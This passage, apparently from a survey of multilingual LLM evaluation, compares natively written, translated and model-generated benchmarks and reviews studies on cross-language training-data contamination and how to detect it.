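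| Wordplay | A French riddle about the owner of "my dog Michel" | That *mon chien Michel* sounds like Mont Saint-Michel |
| Culture and traditions | Flight dates for a trip to Cancún that covers Candlemas and two full weekends | That Candlemas is on 2 February |
| Mathematics with local content | The cost of a refrigerator in Tijuana, including tax refunds | The local slang for money and the local tax rate |

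In one question, a refrigerator costs "20 *milagritos*", slang for 20,000 pesos, with sales tax included. The buyer makes 12 monthly payments, each equal to the tax on the original price, and then gets back the tax on the total paid. The answer key implies a tax rate of 8%, the reduced rate in Mexico's northern border region, instead of the usual 16%. At 8%, the original price includes 20,000 × 0.08/1.08 ≈ 1,481 pesos of tax, and 12 payments come to about 17,778 pesos.

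The answer key gives a final cost of 16,355.56 pesos, which is the total minus 8%. But a model could reasonably treat the total as a price that includes tax, as in the first step, and subtract only about 1,317 pesos. Its answer of about 16,461 would get no credit. Local questions can have doubtful answer keys too, and a reviewer would have to know about Tijuana's taxes to notice this one.

The French riddles would make no sense in English, so Fabbri and colleagues translated only the questions on culture and mathematics. Here is how much better or worse 14 models did in English than in the original language, in points:

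| Category | French | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture and traditions | −5.0 | +3.5 | +1.4 |
| Mathematics with local content | +1.0 | +19.1 | +12.5 |

The models did much better on the Spanish and Chinese mathematics problems in English, the reverse of what MultiLoKo found for most languages. Fabbri and colleagues conclude from individual cases that models recall the background knowledge for these problems more reliably in English. Better recall in English is plausible for a tax rate, which people discuss in many languages, but less plausible for a town's radio station.

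Translation may also have helped. Translators worked from the logic of a question rather than its literal words, and an English version of the refrigerator problem that says "20,000 pesos" would remove one of its difficulties. The team had also kept only questions that at least three of five leading models got wrong in the original language, which by itself favours the English versions. But these explanations should also apply to French mathematics, where the gain was only one point on 77 questions. Differences between question writers may be part of the explanation, as with Tagalog in MultiLoKo.

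Scale AI's *MultiNRC* tests local reasoning in three of the world's best-documented languages. The best of the 14 models tested in 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro, answered 49% of its questions correctly, scoring 76% on French wordplay and about 24% on Spanish mathematics. The top score on the leaderboard has since risen to 65.2%, and seven models are above 57%.

### Local tests for Indian languages

OpenAI made a native set for India, IndQA, that is about twice the size of MultiNRC. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 Indian experts, including journalists, poets and a chess grandmaster, wrote its 2,278 questions. The questions are in 12 languages, including Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians speak, and cover topics from food and sport to law and temple architecture. OpenAI says it made the set because the best models now score so close together on its translated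 MMLU that the test can no longer measure progress.

Most of the answers are too long for exact match. The experts wrote a list of criteria for each question and assigned points to each criterion, and a model checks which criteria an answer meets. The score is the points earned divided by the points available, so an answer can get partial credit, as with F1.

At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 scored 34.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.3%, Grok 4 28.5% and GPT-4o 20.3%, according to Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site. Much stronger models have come out since, so these figures are a better guide to the test's difficulty in 2025 than to what current models can do. OpenAI warns against comparing scores between languages, because each language has different questions. It also kept only questions that most of its own models at the time failed, which may have put those models at a disadvantage against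 other companies' models.

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published a collection of tests in July 2026, *Inspect India Evals* (2026). It includes a multilingual MMLU in 16 Indian languages and a separate test of Indian cultural knowledge. Among five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the 24-billion-parameter Sarvam-M, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, beat larger models on the cultural test. This suggests that training data can matter more than size for local knowledge, although the comparison covers only five models, and their makers trained them differently.

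The number of local tests also makes models harder to compare. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), no Indian-language benchmark has become a common standard among Indian developers. Sarvam AI reports its 105-billion-parameter model's results on IndiVibe, and Krutrim AI uses BharatBench. BharatGen evaluates its PARAM-2 model on SANSKRITI, a cultural test, and on Hindi versions of MMLU and HellaSwag. Foreign developers also report results on tests like the Hindi MMLU, so it may be the easiest of these for comparing PARAM-2 with models from abroad, even though many of its questions are about the United States.

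## The difficulty of generated questions

A language model can write test questions that are correct and fluent but much easier or harder than the ones people write, and published comparisons differ on which happens. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) found that most models scored higher on generated questions. In *YourBench*, Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for a generated copy of part of MMLU.

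Both comparisons are in English, as are most of the others. GPT-4-turbo's Faroese questions were often ungrammatical, and bad grammar tends to lower scores. Strong models rarely write ungrammatical English, so the differences below come mostly from the content of the questions.

### Reading questions that came out easier

Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rebuild two human-written tests. In both, the model being tested reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question about it. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. One passage describes a fire that destroyed nearly everything a man owned except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. DROP questions require counting, adding or comparing figures from the passage.

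The instructions written for human question writers worked badly as prompts, so the researchers wrote new ones. In the final versions, GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions per passage, further model calls checked each question against a list of requirements, and the program kept the first one that passed. For DROP, a question had to need more than one part of the passage and no outside knowledge. For CondaQA, it had to be about a consequence of the negation, without repeating the negated statement.

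One of the researchers judged 16 outputs from each promising prompt, and refinement continued until the prompts stopped improving. All 16 questions from the final DROP prompt were valid, but only 88.7% were valid in a larger sample of about 100. For CondaQA, 72.8% of 114 questions were valid.

Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared generated and human questions side by side, without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated question slightly more often, but only by 11 pairs to 10 for CondaQA and 8 to 6 for DROP, and they rated the rest as ties. So the generated questions looked about as good as the human ones. Here is how five models scored on them, in % (accuracy for CondaQA, F1 for DROP):

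| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Most of the 21-point average gain on generated DROP questions comes from an unusually hard human sample. Gill and colleagues used only the questions that earlier researchers had picked out and edited for a separate purpose. On 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, GPT-4o scored 83.1%, only 1.7 points below its score on the generated ones. On a larger set of human questions from the same earlier project, o3-mini scored 84.3% and Llama 70.9%, which reduces their gains to 6.6 and 3.7 points.

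The CondaQA sample doesn't have this problem, because o3-mini scored the same on it as on the full set. All five models scored higher on the generated CondaQA questions, by an average of 6.8 points. This is decent evidence that the generated questions were easier, though probably not by as much as the DROP column suggests.

CondaQA also has a stricter measure, which gives a model credit only if it answers a question correctly for all four versions of its passage: the original, one that rephrases the negation, one that changes what the negation applies to and one that removes it. On this measure, the generated sets were easier than the human ones for GPT-4o, which scored 47.7% on the generated sets and 37.2% on the human sets, but harder for Llama, which scored 36.4% on the generated sets and 51.2% on the human sets.

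The five models ranked in the same order on both versions of DROP, but GPT-4o went from last place on the human CondaQA questions to first on the generated ones. Spearman's coefficient between the two CondaQA rankings is −0.3. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human ones even for comparing models, but the sample is too small to support a strong conclusion about ranking. Only 59 generated CondaQA questions passed all the checks, and the best and worst models' scores on them differ by fewer than five questions. Of those 59, 44 had a full set of four usable passages.

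### An MMLU copy that came out harder

YourBench turns any collection of documents into a test. It splits each document into passages, and a model summarizes the whole document. Several models then write questions from a passage and the summary, each with a quotation that supports the answer. A program removes questions whose quotations don't closely match the source and keeps one question from each group of near-duplicates. In a separate trial on recent documents, 20 annotators checked 2,000 of the questions and found about 85% valid.

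To compare the tool with a human test, Shashidhar and colleagues chose seven MMLU subjects and gave YourBench a few Wikipedia pages on each. It wrote multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU for less than $2 per subject. Eight models, from Llama 2 7B to Qwen2.5 72B, took both versions. Averaged over the subjects, their scores were about 8 points lower on the generated questions, but the average hides large differences between subjects. Here are the scores averaged over the eight models, in %:

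| Subject | Original MMLU | Generated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 65.6 | 73.2 | +7.6 |
| Virology | 51.4 | 57.8 | +6.4 |
| Nutrition | 75.3 | 77.7 | +2.4 |
| International law | 79.4 | 77.2 | −2.3 |
| Astronomy | 75.3 | 66.7 | −8.6 |
| World religions | 81.1 | 52.7 | −28.4 |
| Social science | 83.4 | 47.7 | −35.7 |

Social science and world religions account for the whole drop. On the other five subjects, the generated questions were about one point easier on average. The claim that YourBench generates harder questions than MMLU's therefore depends on those two subjects.

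The scores in those two subjects are odd. On the original social science questions, Qwen2.5 72B scored 91%. On the generated ones it scored 52%, only 1.5 points more than the 7-billion-parameter model of the same series. If the large model got 91% of the sound questions right and guessed on the faulty ones, wrong or ambiguous answer keys could produce this pattern only if about 59% of the questions were faulty. Annotators found that about 15% were faulty in the other documents. Perhaps many of the questions are about small details of the Wikipedia pages that neither model knows, but someone would have to read the questions to find out.

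Earlier exposure could also have raised scores on the original MMLU (see the next section), but it would explain this pattern only if it were concentrated in the same two subjects.

Shashidhar and colleagues also report that the generated test ranks the models in the same order as the original, with a Spearman's coefficient of 1. Averages recalculated from the paper's subject scores do give the same order on both tests. The overall averages printed in the paper don't match those scores, and they put Qwen2.5 7B second on the generated test and fourth on the original.

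The models in second, third and fourth place on the generated test scored 69.9%, 69.6% and 69.3%, with a standard error of roughly 0.9 points each, so their exact order is partly luck. On the original questions, the same three models are almost 6 points apart. The generated test clearly separates strong models from weak ones, but it is worse than the original at separating models of similar strength.

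### Thirteen models on questions from twelve datasets

Majurski and Matuszek (2025) compared more models in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. Their program splits a document at its section headings, and a model lists the topics in each section that would make good, difficult questions. For each topic, the model writes one question, the correct answer and an explanation of why that answer is right. The explanation is meant to keep the model from giving a wrong answer and isn't part of the test.

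They applied this to 100 passages from each of 12 datasets for which people had already written questions. Thirteen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4.1, answered both the human and the generated questions without seeing the passages. The rank correlation was 0.91 over the multiple-choice questions, pooled from five of the models, but only 0.61 when the tested models had to write their answers.

The result also depended on which model wrote the questions. The rank correlation was 0.25 with multiple-choice questions from Llama 3.2 3B alone and 0.92 with those from Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%. The rank correlation for one generator is a poor predictor of the rank correlation for another, and a developer who switches to a cheaper model may get a much worse test.

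The 0.91 probably overstates how well generated questions match purely human ones. Most of the original questions made no sense without their passage, so Llama 4 Maverick reworded them in all but one dataset and wrote wrong options where there were none. For example, "What day was the game played on?" became a question about Super Bowl 50 that also names the stadium and the city. These changes make the human questions more like generated ones. Llama 4 Maverick's own questions also agreed best with the resulting set, although Majurski and Matuszek report that rewording with either of two other models made little difference.

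They also tried to reproduce part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, without rewording its questions. Instead, a model wrote questions from six open textbooks in subjects such as biology, physics and psychology. The researchers did not match the topics to those of the original questions, but the rank correlation over the 13 models was still 0.83. They read 120 of the generated questions and found no errors in 111. The 0.83 correlation is better evidence than the 0.91 that generated questions can rank models, at least when the models differ as much as these do.

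### Generated and translated questions in Italian

One comparison covers a language other than English. In *STELLAR-E*, a Deutsche Bank project, Sordo, Du and colleagues (2026) generated questions without source documents. The user supplies a list of question types. Gemini 1.5 Pro suggests topics for each type and writes questions and answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rates them from 1 to 10. The program retries questions or answers rated below 8 and discards them if they don't improve.

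Two further steps are optional. One removes questions that are too similar to each other, and the other rewords questions to make them harder. Sordo and colleagues compared the results with Mintaka, a set of questions that people wrote in English and professional translators put into Italian. They also made a machine translation into Italian. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much weaker Llama 2 13B each answered 1,500 questions per set, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored their answers from 1 to 10:

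| Language | Questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Native | 8.17 | 5.69 |
| | Generated, similar ones removed | 9.14 | 7.33 |
| | Generated, also reworded to be harder | 8.74 | 6.78 |
| Italian | Professional translation | 8.00 | 4.28 |
| | Machine translation | 8.23 | 4.20 |
| | Generated, similar ones removed | 8.86 | 4.51 |
| | Generated, also reworded to be harder | 8.58 | 4.35 |

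The generated questions were easier in every case, even after the rewording. The gap was largest for the weak model in English, where it scored 1.09 points higher on the final version than on the native test. The generated English test therefore made the two models look closer together than the native one did, while the generated Italian test made them look slightly further apart.

The Italian set that Sordo and colleagues call "real" is a professional translation, so the Italian half of their study compares generated questions with two translations, one professional and one by machine. For Gemini, the machine translation came closer to the professional one than the generated questions did, and for Llama the two were about equally close. That is unsurprising, since both translations contain the same questions. The study doesn't show how any of the three sets compares with questions that Italians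 wrote for Italians.

### Questions that need several documents

The largest difference in the opposite direction comes from a test of search. Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *CoverSynth*, a tool from Scale AI, generated questions for systems that look for the relevant documents in a company's files. One of its test collections, RepLiQA, consists of fictional documents and comes with human questions. Every system tested found all the required documents for 91% of the human questions, but for only 12% of the generated ones. (The paper gives the number of systems as 12 in some places and 9 in others.)

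The generated questions are harder partly by design. A human question in RepLiQA needs a single passage, while CoverSynth also generates questions that combine several passages or require using one document to find the next. If a system independently finds each document 90% of the time, it will find all three documents a question needs only about 73% of the time.

Some of the difficulty may also be spurious. To test the answer keys, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 answer questions from the passages marked as required, then removed one passage at a time. On the generated RepLiQA questions, removing a passage made the answer wrong in only 49% of cases. So about half of the passages may have been unnecessary, and a system could lose credit for leaving out a document it didn't need.

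On TechQA, a collection of technical support notes, the generated questions were not consistently harder than the human ones. The difference varied by model, and the generated set leaned slightly towards easy questions by the paper's own measure of difficulty. RepLiQA's human questions were probably exceptionally easy.

When a human-written test is too easy, a harder generated one can separate models better. Sharma and colleagues made 12 comparisons between Claude models on both generated and human-written questions, such as Opus 5 against the smaller Sonnet 5 with the same search software. The stronger model was significantly ahead in all 12 comparisons on the generated questions, but in only 4 on the human-written ones. The human-written sets had three to five times as many questions, so sample size doesn't explain the generated sets' better separation.

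These results are fairly consistent with each other. Generated questions tend to be easier when a model writes one question about one passage, and harder when the method requires several steps or obscure details. The choice of human questions affects the comparison just as much. Gill and colleagues compared their DROP questions with an unusually hard sample, and Sharma and colleagues compared theirs with an unusually easy one.

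### Copied wording and extra detail

One common explanation for easy generated questions is that they reuse the wording of the source. In an example from Majurski and Matuszek, the passage says that French naval deployments in 1757 defended the Fortress of Louisbourg in Canada and secured the sea route to Quebec. The generated question asks in what year they did so, in almost exactly the same words. A model that can see the passage only needs to find the matching sentence. To try to prevent this, MultiWikiQA includes a rewording step and CoverSynth checks for overlapping words.

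*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) measures how much copied words matter in a related task, classifying documents by subject. It consists of 62,899 documents that 25 models wrote on assigned subjects, such as agriculture or law. The systems tested are mostly embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that a simple classifier can use to assign it to one of 21 subjects. The subject's name appears in the first 200 words of 19.1% of the SHELF documents, compared with 6.1% of passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of older books.

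Bommarito then deleted all the words that name a document's subject, topics or type. As a control, he deleted the same number of random words from the same documents. Removing the label words lowered the average score by 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 on Gutenberg, while removing random words changed almost nothing. (The score is F1, here calculated for each subject and then averaged.)

Copied labels therefore make SHELF easier, but they explain only a small part of the difference. The same models scored about 80% on SHELF and 43% on Gutenberg, and the gap narrowed only from 37 points to 34 after the deletions. The rest may come from the documents. A model told to write about agriculture will stick to the subject, while a passage from the middle of a novel may not make its subject clear.

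The models' rankings were much more consistent than their scores. Across 24 embedding models, the rank correlation was 0.87 between SHELF and Gutenberg, 0.77 between SHELF and a set of library catalogue records, and 0.96 between the two human collections. Removing the label words barely changed the order of the models.

The same method would work for generated questions. A researcher could reword the parts of each question that overlap with the passage, reword an equal number of other words as a control, and compare the drops in score. Simply telling the generator to avoid the source's words can also change the content. When Bommarito told models not to use topic words as labels, the documents covered their assigned topics 11.7 points less often.

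Length is a less reliable explanation. Gill and colleagues found that the generated CondaQA questions averaged 18 words and the human ones 27, and suggested that the shorter questions might be less complex. But Majurski and Matuszek found that their generated questions were usually longer than the human ones, and that the longest were the easiest. They think the extra detail helps a model recall the right facts.

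Both explanations can be right. In a reading test, a long question may contain an extra condition that the model has to check against the passage. Without a passage, extra detail mostly works as a hint, as with the name of the stadium in the Super Bowl question. Comparing average lengths doesn't show whether the extra words are conditions or hints. A better test would change one detail at a time in the same questions, adding or removing it, and measure whether scores rise or fall.

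### Filters that remove hard questions

Almost every method for generating questions discards some of them, and the discarded questions may be harder than the ones it keeps. Suppose a model writes 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and the model being tested gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Its score on all 100 is 74%. If a filter keeps 54 of the easy questions but only 20 of the hard ones, the score rises to about 79%, although no question has changed.

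Gill and colleagues used two such filters after the automatic checks. One researcher kept only valid questions, and then three people answered each one. The team dropped every question on which no two of them agreed. People may disagree because a question is ambiguous, but also because it is hard and some of them got it wrong. The team paid $1,744 for 1,242 answers, so few projects will check this thoroughly.

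DROP's human writers could submit a question only if BiDAF, a reading model from 2016, failed to answer it. Their questions therefore had to be difficult at least for the models of the time, while GPT-4 Turbo's questions had to be clear and valid. These rules, rather than who wrote the questions, may explain some of the difference between the human and generated questions.

A filter's effect is simple to detect if the makers keep the rejected questions. People can answer a sample of them and remove the broken ones, and models can then take the rest. If models scored much lower on these than on the accepted questions, that would show the filter had been making the test easier. Sordo and colleagues came closest to this check by reporting scores after different steps. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.43 on the generated questions before the two optional steps, 9.14 after the removal of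 similar questions and 8.74 after the rewording. Both steps made the test harder, but every version had already been through the quality ratings, whose effect is unknown.

### Narrow coverage

A generated test can cover only what is in its source documents, and may not cover all of it. A few Wikipedia pages can't cover everything in MMLU's world religions questions. Even with good documents, a model may keep writing questions about the most obvious facts. Majurski and Matuszek had the model list topics first to prevent this. GPT-4.1's questions were clear and correct, but they were still more alike than the human-written ones.

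Narrow coverage can make a test easier or harder, depending on what is missing. It is a distribution shift like the ones discussed above, and an average score will not show it. A researcher can find it by grouping the source passages by topic and counting the groups that have no question. Sharma and colleagues did this for their collections. On RepLiQA, 57% of the topic groups had no human-written question, and 2% had no generated one. On TechQA, the figures were 31% and 18%.

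So human-written tests can also be narrow samples of a company's documents. But the comparison favours CoverSynth, which deliberately spreads its questions over the collection, while the human writers may have had no reason to do so. Even coverage also isn't necessarily useful, because employees may ask about three documents every day and never open the others. Only records of real questions would show which documents they ask about.

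### Generators that favour themselves

Questions generated by a model may be easier for that model than for others, because they are written in its own style and cover topics it handles well. Models from the same company could share this advantage. A high score on its own questions doesn't establish the advantage, since the questions may be easy for every model. A better test compares the model's gain on the generated questions with the gains of other models.

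In the scores from Gill and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo gained 3.0 points on the CondaQA questions it generated, while the other four models gained 7.8 on average. On DROP, it gained 22.5 points and the others 20.4. These small samples show no clear advantage for GPT-4 Turbo on its own questions.

The evidence is mixed on whether models have an advantage on questions generated by a related model. On the CondaQA questions, OpenAI's other two models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, gained 12.5 points on average, while the Llama and Qwen models gained 3.0. On DROP, the two groups gained about the same. Bommarito also found no consistent pattern when four language models sorted the SHELF documents by subject. Their accuracy on documents from their own family ranged from 5.3 points lower to 2.7 points higher than on other documents.

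The risk is greater when a model also scores the answers. In STELLAR-E, Gemini models wrote the questions and reference answers, checked them and scored the results, and one of the two tested models was also a Gemini model. Gemini scored higher on the final generated questions than on the human-written or professionally translated ones, by 0.57 points in English and 0.58 in Italian. Llama 2 gained 1.09 points in English but only 0.07 in Italian. The two tested models differ too much in strength to tell whether Gemini benefited from being tested and scored by models from its own family.

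A convincing test of whether generated questions favour models from the generator's family would need several generators and several tested models from different companies, with every model answering every set. The questions would show this bias if models consistently scored higher on their own family's questions than their scores on the other sets predict. Majurski and Matuszek already have such results, since each of their 13 models both wrote and answered questions. Open-ended answers would also need judges from several companies, because a single judge could score its own family too highly even if the questions were unbiased.

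## Test questions already seen in training

MMLU's questions and answers have been on the public internet since 2020, and developers train language models largely on text from the internet. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close versions of them, in a model's training data. The model may answer such questions from memory, and those answers are weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. Contamination usually raises scores, but its effect on the native-synthetic gap depends on which of the two tests was in the training data.

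### How exposure reaches each kind of test

Models may have already seen a translated benchmark's questions in the original English. If someone translates MMLU into Danish tomorrow, no model will have seen the Danish questions, but most have probably seen the English ones. If what they remember carries over to Danish, their translated scores will be too high, and the gap between translated and native scores will grow.

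Building a native benchmark from public exams reduces the gap. People preparing for the Danish citizenship test practise on old papers, so the questions and answers are probably on several websites. A model that learned from an old paper that Danish judges may not wear religious symbols in court does know that fact, but its score will overstate how well it does on questions that never appeared in an old paper.

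A generated benchmark has new questions, but the model may have read the source documents in training. Most current models have probably read the Wikipedia articles behind MultiWikiQA, but this should help only a little because the test supplies the article anyway. When a test doesn't supply the article, a generated question tests whether the model learned the facts, and reading about them in training is a legitimate way to learn them. Having read the sources probably increases the gap between synthetic and native scores, but by less than for a translated test.

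Let *c* be the share of a test's questions that the model has seen, and *u* the number of points by which this raises its accuracy on them. With *s* for the synthetic test and *n* for the native one,

measured gap = true gap + *c*ₛ*u*ₛ − *c*ₙ*u*ₙ

Suppose that during training a model saw 90% of the questions in a native exam and the originals of 60% of the questions in a translated test, and that it scores 10 points higher on questions it has seen. Its translated score is then 6 points too high and its native score 9 points too high, so the gap (translated minus native) is 3 points too low. The measured gap could therefore be zero even though both scores are inflated.

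Heavy exposure to test questions in training could plausibly raise a model's score by about ten points. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on three copies of six English tests averaged 53.3% on them, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on a similar number of clean examples.

### Exposure in one language and scores in another

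Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, tested whether memory carries over between languages. They had Llama 3 8B translate the test questions of MMLU, ARC and MathQA (multiple-choice maths problems) into seven languages. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each translated test, going through it 36 times, and gave each copy the original English test. Here are some of the scores, in %:

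| Language of the extra training | MMLU | ARC | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 63.8 | 60.8 | 42.0 |
| English (the test itself) | 98.0 | 91.6 | 97.8 |
| Spanish | 80.6 | 73.3 | 94.0 |
| French | 79.2 | 74.9 | 95.1 |
| German | 65.3 | 61.2 | 88.2 |
| Chinese | 71.1 | 56.2 | 86.6 |
| Korean | 68.1 | 46.2 | 81.7 |

The English MMLU score rose by between 1.4 points (German) and 16.8 points (Spanish), although the model was not trained on any English questions in the experiment. Qwen1.5 7B gained 1.9 to 17.4 points in the same experiment. The results on ARC were mixed, perhaps because the translations were poor.

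Translated benchmarks raise the reverse question of how much exposure to the English questions helps in other languages. Yao and colleagues also tested the Llama copies on MMLU in several languages. The copy trained on the English questions averaged only 52.0%, the second-lowest result of any training language, and the French copy did best. English exposure may therefore carry over less than the table suggests. The training was also extreme, since ordinary training data may contain a test question a few times among trillions of words. The experiment shows that memorized answers can carry over between languages, but not how much this has inflated any published score.

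The developers of Bloomz, a multilingual model, trained it on FLORES, a translation test with the same sentences in about 200 languages. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, found that Bloomz got BLEU scores of 40 to 90 when translating FLORES sentences into eight languages, including Tamil and Malayalam. On two other test sets for translation from English into Tamil, Malayalam and Odia, its scores were close to zero.

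Bloomz had memorised the sentences in the target language and could produce them from very different inputs. It scored above 10 when translating into a few languages from Ewe or Maori, which it had not been trained on. Names seem to help trigger this recall. When Tan and colleagues replaced every name in the input, Bloomz's scores fell by 10 to 20 points. Scores for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reported exposure to FLORES, also fell by about 10, so only the part of Bloomz's drop beyond that is evidence of memorisation. Localising the names in a translated benchmark might weaken recall in the same way, though probably not by much.

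### A test with other questions' correct answers

Developers usually look for contamination by searching for copied text, but a translated test shares little text with its original. Yao and colleagues tried three existing detection methods on their models. One, which prompts a model to write out the answer options from memory, detected the models trained on English tests but none of those trained on translations.

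They then devised a test called choice confusion, which replaces the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. For example, a question about the number of justices on the US Supreme Court might have the options "nine", "John Constable", "photosynthesis" and "the Treaty of Versailles". Such questions are very easy for a model that understands them. A model that has only memorised which answers are correct will recognise all four options and may pick any of them.

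The untrained Llama model's score rose from 63.8% on the ordinary MMLU to 90.1% on this version, while the score of the copy trained on Spanish questions fell from 80.6% to 62.8%. The contrast was weaker on MathQA, where most options are numbers and a number from another question still looks plausible. The untrained model gained 13.6 points, and the contaminated copies gained between 0.3 and 5.9.

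The method is less convincing on models whose training data is unknown. Yao and colleagues applied it to 12 open models and flagged Phi-2 on MMLU because it gained only 1.2 points. But Phi-2 scored 23.8% on the ordinary version and 25.0% on the version with easier options, about what guessing would give (25%). A model that guesses gains nothing from easier options, whether or not it was trained on the test. They also flagged GLM4 on ARC for gaining only 5.5 points, but it started at 86.4% and could have gained at most 13.6. Today's best models start even closer to 100% on these tests, which leaves very little gain to measure.

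### Arabic questions and English scores

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, ran a similar experiment with four small open models. They fine-tuned each model on English MMLU questions from outside the test, and added Arabic translations of none, 10%, 50% or all of the test questions. Each model then took the English test. The table shows its accuracy, and also how often it gave the same answer to a question in English, Arabic and French, in %:

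| Model | Accuracy, no Arabic | Accuracy, all Arabic | Agreement, no Arabic | Agreement, half | Agreement, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7 | 69.0 | 23.9 | 31.0 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3 | 58.1 | 9.0 | 79.9 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2 | 43.1 | 17.6 | 52.6 | 34.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0 | 28.4 | 27.4 | 72.3 | 85.1 |

English accuracy rose in all four models with each increase in the share of Arabic test questions used in training, from none to all. Gemma's gain is weak evidence because its accuracy started below chance and ended only slightly above it. Part of the rise could also come from more training on multiple-choice questions in general. Models given more of the Arabic test questions got more training overall, and Abbas and colleagues had no comparison group trained on the same number of Arabic questions from outside the test.

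On the reading test XQuAD, three models improved but Mistral's score fell from 30.2 to 11.4. Remembering a question matters less when the model is given a passage containing the answer, as it is in XQuAD.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect the exposure with Min-K%++, a likelihood probe that rates a text as more likely to have been in the training data if its words are unusually predictable to the model. Such probes are usually scored by the probability that they rate a text the model has seen above one it hasn't, so 0.5 is chance. On MMLU, the probe scored between 0.33 and 0.44 for every model and level of exposure. It examined the English wording of the questions, but the models had seen them in Arabic.

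### Why agreement across languages isn't proof

The agreement figures in the table come from an alternative to the likelihood probe. The researchers shuffled the options, put each question to the model in three languages, and counted how often all three answers matched. They reasoned that a model that has memorised a question should give the same answer in any language. A model that guessed independently each time would give three matching answers on 1/4 × 1/4 = 6.25% of the questions.

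But a model that knows the subject should also give the same answers in all three languages. If it gets 90% right in each language and its mistakes are independent, it will be correct in all three on 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the questions. Strong models will therefore show high agreement even on questions they have never seen.

A weak model can also agree with itself for a trivial reason, such as always choosing option B. Gemma's results look more like this than like memorization. Its agreement reached 85.1%, but its accuracy on the English test was only 28.4%. If its accuracy was similar in the agreement test, it must have given the same wrong answer in all three languages to more than half of the questions. By contrast, Mistral had the largest gain in accuracy and the smallest rise in agreement. Abbas and colleagues describe the measure as a diagnostic, not proof of exposure, and suggest that future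 work separate agreement on correct answers from agreement on wrong ones.

### Audits of models in use

In *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024), Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram of Microsoft tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, for accidental exposure to seven multilingual benchmarks. A model trained on a test file may assign a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a random one, so they compared the published order with 768 shuffled ones. They found signs of contamination in 45 of the 49 model-benchmark pairs.

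This was an alarming result in 2024, but the method can give both false positives and false negatives. It assumes that the order of the questions carries no information, whereas in XQuAD several questions in a row are about the same passage, so a model could prefer that order without having seen the test. The method also missed four of the six models that Yao and colleagues had trained directly on English test questions. Ahuja and colleagues note that it can't measure how much contamination there is.

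Uppadhyay and colleagues repeated the exercise in October 2026 with seven models released between 2024 and 2026. One of their methods, STAMP, compares how a model handles the original wording of a question with how it handles nine rewordings. A clear advantage on the original suggests that the model has seen it. Here are the shares of model-language pairs that they flagged:

| Test | How people made it | Released | Flagged (%) |
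|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (recognising paraphrases) | Translation | 2019 | 67.9 |
| MGSM | Translation | 2022 | 45.5 |
| Global MMLU | Translation | 2024 | 1.7 |
| INCLUDE (regional exams) | Native | 2024 | 1.0 |
| MILU (Indian exams) | Native | 2024 | 0.0 |

At the threshold used, about 5% of clean pairs should be flagged by chance, so the results for the three newer tests show no sign of exposure. A test's age seems to matter more than whether it is native or translated. Global MMLU could still have inherited exposure, because a model that learned the questions in English should do equally well on every Danish wording, and STAMP would find no difference between them.

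Their second method is a quiz in which the model must pick the original question out from slightly reworded versions. On MGSM, the models recognised 44.0% of the English questions and 29.6% of those in other languages. Guessing would give 20%. But the quiz also includes the test's name, which accounts for part of the score. When Uppadhyay and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B the same 100 English questions under two different test names, its recognition rate changed by 23 points.

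*None of the Others* (2025) changes the answer options so that a model can't pick the answer it remembers. Average accuracy on MMLU fell by 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish, so the translated questions were as vulnerable as the originals. On a private Spanish university test, it fell by 50.2% in English and 49.8% in Spanish. The larger fall on the public test is consistent with contamination, but models also lost about half their accuracy on the private questions, which they had never seen, so most of the fall must have another cause.

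Developers rarely publish their own contamination checks. Of the 23 model releases that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined, only three included any, and all three used techniques designed for English tests.

### Keeping questions hidden

The simplest defence is to keep some of the questions private, as Meta did with half of MultiLoKo. This works against copying, but it has limits. Anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet sends the questions to the company that makes it. Keeping a Danish translation of MMLU private also doesn't keep the English original out of training data.

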